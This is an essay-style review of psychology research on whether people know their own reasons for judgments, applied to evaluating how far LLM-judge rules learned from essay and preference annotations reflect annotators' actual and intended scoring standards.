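A stated reason can also be true but incomplete. In a fourth study, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon". On average, this doubled the chance that they would later give a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. But a student who said "My mother uses Tide" may have been giving one real reason and leaving out another.

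These studies do not show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. They also asked for reasons only after the judgment. Annotators who know in advance that they will have to explain a score might pay more attention to their reasons, or might favor reasons that are easy to write down.

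### Comparing people's reports with outsiders' guesses

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a long application for a job as a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, to measure how much each one changed the applicant's average ratings. The participants then reported how much each detail had influenced them, and observers who had not seen the application guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

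| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation between participants' reports and actual effects | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants were accurate about their judgments of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Both groups probably relied on the common belief that good credentials indicate intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

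The low correlations are less conclusive than they look, because each seems to rest on only five details. With five pairs of numbers, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The correlations also use group averages, which can hide individuals who knew their own reasons well. A later reanalysis of the data found evidence that the participants did have access to their reasons.

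Outsiders' guesses would be a useful control in tests of whether an LLM judge's reasons agree with the annotators'. The reasons may match only because both the judge and the annotators give the usual reasons for a low score. A researcher could show the essays and scores to people who had not graded them and ask them to guess the annotators' reasons. If the guesses match the annotators' comments as well as the judge's reasons do, the judge may be no better than an outsider at identifying why a particular essay got its score.

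Annotators' reports should be most accurate when an influence is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible explanations, as when a teacher gives a blank page a zero. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be especially poor at noticing the effects of order, position and contrast, such as when a mediocre essay seems worse because the previous one was excellent. They also expect people to overlook the effects of things that did not happen. Because they expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, it would be better to collect comments right after each score than at the end of the day.

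### Stated weights and estimated weights

Psychologists have also tested self-knowledge by comparing the weight people say they give each criterion with the weight estimated from their decisions. For example, a teacher might grade 100 essays that other people have already scored for evidence, organization and word choice. The teacher then states how much each criterion counted, and a regression estimates how much each one affected the grades.

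Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind in 1971. According to Nisbett and Wilson, most participants were clinical psychologists, who diagnosed patients from personality test scores, or stockbrokers, who judged stocks from figures such as growth potential. Every study that compared stated and estimated weights found "serious discrepancies" between them.

Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies found at least some correspondence, which they attribute to professional training. Clinicians learn which test scores indicate severe illness, so they could probably have listed fairly accurate weights before seeing any patients. A fair test of self-knowledge would therefore check whether clinicians' reports predict their decisions better than the weights they learned in training do, or the weights they would expect a colleague to use.

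The same applies to essay raters who have learned a rubric. They may report accurately that evidence counted most, but only because the rubric gave evidence the most weight. Their comments are then a reasonable guide to the scores, but add little to what a researcher could learn from the rubric.

A poor match between stated and estimated weights does not always mean that people lack self-knowledge, because the estimates can be wrong. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, criticize the classic studies for often requiring more than 100 judgments, which may have tired people or led them to use simpler strategies than usual. They also note that simple regressions can miss preferences for a middle value. Suppose a teacher gives essays of 200, 400 and 600 words a 3, a 5 and a 3. A straight line fitted to these scores is flat, so the regression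 gives length a weight of zero, even though the teacher would be right to say that length mattered.

Some people don't use weights. A teacher might first reject any essay that ignores the assignment, then judge the rest by their evidence. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, developed a method that allows for different strategies. In five studies, participants made choices and reported how they had made them, and the researchers compared each person's report with a computational model of that person's choices.

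People may also know their policy but find it hard to put into numbers. Cash and Oppenheimer had participants report the importance of each attribute both by rating it from 1 to 9 and by dividing 100% among all the attributes. A teacher could rate evidence and organization 9 each but assign 70% to evidence and 20% to organization. A researcher who had only the ratings would conclude that the teacher did not know evidence mattered more.

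Recognizing a policy may be easier than describing it. The psychologists Reilly and Doherty found that people showed better self-insight when they picked out their own policy from a set. To test distilled rules the same way, a researcher could learn a separate rule from each of ten teachers' scores, show every teacher all ten rules, and ask which one is theirs. A teacher who guessed would be right one time in ten. The rules would have to be specific, because even a teacher with perfect self-knowledge could not pick out their own if the criterion in all ten was "sufficient evidence".

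In one of Cash and Oppenheimer's own studies, participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary houses that varied on six attributes. They then reported the weights they had used, and most repeated the procedure a day or two later. The resulting measures of self-knowledge were reliable across the two sessions.

This design would be harder to use with essays because the qualities of real essays tend to be correlated, whereas a computer can combine the attributes of imaginary houses in any way.

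### Criteria that change during grading

Even accurate reasons may describe a standard that the annotator did not use throughout the task. In Shankar and colleagues' 2024 study of EvalGen, a tool for building LLM evaluators, people revised their criteria while grading. Similarly, the rubric writers in Bai and colleagues' smallest study found flaws in their own rubrics by applying them.

Suppose a teacher takes off one point for unsupported claims in the first 50 essays, then decides the penalty should be two points and applies that to the next 50. A rule learned from all 100 scores might set the penalty at about 1.5 points, which the teacher never used. If a researcher interviews the teacher at the end, the teacher will probably describe the two-point penalty. That report could be accurate about the teacher's current standard but wrong about the first 50 scores.

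A researcher can check whether a teacher's standards changed during scoring by mixing 20 early essays into the last batch without their original scores. If essays with unsupported claims now score lower and the others do not, the teacher has probably become stricter about evidence. The researcher should randomize the order of the essays so that a change in the teacher is not confused with a change in essay quality.

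A change in criteria can be an improvement. The teacher may have realized only after reading 50 essays how much unsupported claims weaken an argument. The later reasons may then be a better guide to how the teacher wants to grade, but a worse guide to the early scores.

### Ratings and choices

People's reasons may also depend on whether they rate texts separately or choose between them. According to the psychologist Tversky, a large body of evidence shows that people give systematically different answers when asked for a preference in logically equivalent ways.

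*Peering Through Preferences* compared two ways of annotating LLM answers. One group of annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another group chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The paper converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and compared them with the second group's choices on 500 pairs.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favored the same answer, or both produced a tie | 40.6% |
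| Only one format produced a tie | 45.0% |
| The formats favored opposite answers | 14.2% |

The researchers emphasize that ratings and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but most of those disagreements involved a tie. Different people did the rating and the choosing, so some disagreement would have occurred even without a change of format. Agreement between a fourth annotator's choices and those of three others was 62.7%, with half credit if only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and choices was 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0/2).

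The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 62.7% comes from comparing one person with a group and the 63.1% comes from comparing two groups, whose combined judgments should be less erratic. The format may therefore have some effect, but the 60% figure overstates it.

The researchers also collected explanations for a few pairs. In one case, annotators who compared the two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Annotators who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Density therefore counted in the answer's favor in one format and against it in the other. It is unclear how much of this was due to the format, because different people did the comparing and the rating.

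A researcher could separate the two effects by having the same annotators use both formats several weeks apart. Until someone does this, it would be safest to test each rule against the reasons annotators gave for the kind of judgment it was learned from, whether ratings or choices.

### Disagreement among annotators

Annotators who use the same format still disagree. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 experts compare long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, which gives a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several annotators) of 0.43:

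(0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.43

All three annotators agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and lowest for the arts (0.35). Lv and colleagues deliberately made the pairs difficult by discarding weak reports before the comparison.

These figures measure agreement on choices, and agreement on reasons could be lower.

Lv and colleagues trained a model to write a rubric for each research question, and a judge using these rubrics matched the experts' majority choice 65.7% of the time. They treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But the limit could be much higher, because a majority vote is often more predictable than one person's choice. Two made-up cases give the same agreement between experts:

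- On 43% of the pairs the choice is obvious and every expert makes it. On the rest, the experts might as well flip a coin. The best possible model would match the majority about 71% of the time.
- On every pair, each expert has an 83% chance of choosing the more popular report. A model that always picked the more popular report would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time.

All three experts agree on about 57% of the pairs in both cases, so the published figures are consistent with either. Having ten experts judge some of the pairs would help distinguish the cases, because the experts would often split evenly in the first but rarely in the second.

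The experts might also each be consistent but follow different policies. If one always prefers the more detailed report and another the more concise one, they will often disagree, even though their choices are predictable from their policies. The experts judged about 1,060 pairs each on average, which should be enough to learn a separate rule for each expert. If a rule learned from some of an expert's choices predicts the rest better than a rule learned from the whole group, some of the disagreement comes from differences in policy.

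### What an averaged rule represents

When annotators follow different policies, a rule can predict their combined scores without describing how any of them scores. Suppose one teacher grades essays only on evidence and another only on organization. If the first gives an essay a 6 and the second gives it a 2, the average is 4. A rule that weights the two criteria equally predicts that average perfectly, but neither teacher gave the essay a 4 or weighed one criterion against the other.

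Majority choices can be stranger still. Suppose three annotators compare essays A, B and C, and each cares about only one criterion.

| Annotator's only criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A | B | C |
| Organization | B | C | A |
| Word choice | C | A | B |

Two of the three annotators prefer essay A to essay B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No rule that gives each essay a single score can reproduce all three majority choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Yet each annotator is consistent and could explain every choice they made.

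An averaged rule can still be useful as a compromise. A school might prefer a grade that reflects both teachers' standards to one that depends on which teacher reads the essay. But the school should present the rule as a compromise, not as either teacher's reason for a score.

Combining annotators' comments can make an averaged rule seem closer to human reasoning than it is. If three annotators each give a different reason for a choice, a rule that includes all three reasons recovers the whole combined list, although no annotator gave more than one. Researchers should therefore also compare the rule with each annotator separately, and compare the annotators with one another.

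### Describing how people score and how they want to score

A distilled rule can accurately describe how people score and still be one they would reject, such as Findeis and colleagues' rule favoring overly long answers. Nisbett and Wilson similarly argue that people who knew about position effects would try to overcome them.

Stated reasons are a poor standard for a rule based on length, because annotators may not have noticed that length affects their scores, or may not want to admit it. Counting the rule as wrong because no annotator mentioned length would penalize a correct discovery. But if researchers count it as right because it predicts the scores, a school could adopt a bias that its teachers would reject.

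Researchers therefore need to decide whether they want to describe how annotators score or state how the annotators would want to score.

| | Describing how people score | Stating how they want to score |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What changes their scores? | Which rule do they accept after seeing its effects? |
| Suitable test | Edit the texts and have people score them | Have people apply the rule and resolve conflicts with their own scores |
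| Use of stated reasons | Hypotheses to test | A first draft of the standard |
| A rule that rewards length | Correct if length itself raises their scores | Wrong if they reject it on reflection |

A researcher could test a description by lengthening 100 essays, restating their points in different words, and having each annotator score either the original or the longer version of an essay. If the longer versions score 0.4 points higher on average, length affects the scores even if no annotator mentions it. If they score the same or lower, the rule may have rewarded length only because longer essays usually contain more evidence. The researcher should test the annotators' stated reasons in the same way, by removing the evidence from some essays and checking whether those essays score lower.

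People readily agree with general guidelines, so asking whether they approve of a rule isn't enough to find out how they want to score. A better method would be to show annotators the texts on which the rule and their own scores differ most. For each text, they would have to change their score, revise the rule or explain why the text is an exception. They could then apply the revised rule to new texts and reconsider it a few weeks later. If they still disagree with one another, there may be no single rule they all accept.

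This test also needs a control, because annotators may defer to a rule that looks official. The researcher could give some annotators a rule with one criterion reversed, such as one that rewards unsupported claims. If annotators change their scores to fit the reversed rule as often as the real one, their acceptance of the real rule is little evidence that it matches their reasoning.

The wording of the questions also matters. Cash and Oppenheimer told participants to report the weights they had used, not how important each attribute seemed when they were asked. Annotators who are told only to explain a score could report either. Researchers could ask "What lowered your score?" and then "Should it have?" to learn both how annotators score and how they want to score.

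Learning how they actually score may help annotators decide how they want to score. In another of Cash and Oppenheimer's studies, people who knew their own weights better were more satisfied with their choices, although this is only a correlation.

People can also accept a standard that does not predict their choices. When Lv and colleagues had an LLM judge score reports using general rubrics that other people had written, the judge's preferences matched the experts' choices only 48.8% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The experts might still agree with those rubrics. General criteria may not distinguish between two good reports, or the judge may have applied them badly.

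If a school removes a length bias from a learned rule, the new scores will probably agree less with the old ones, but that would not be a reason to put the bias back.
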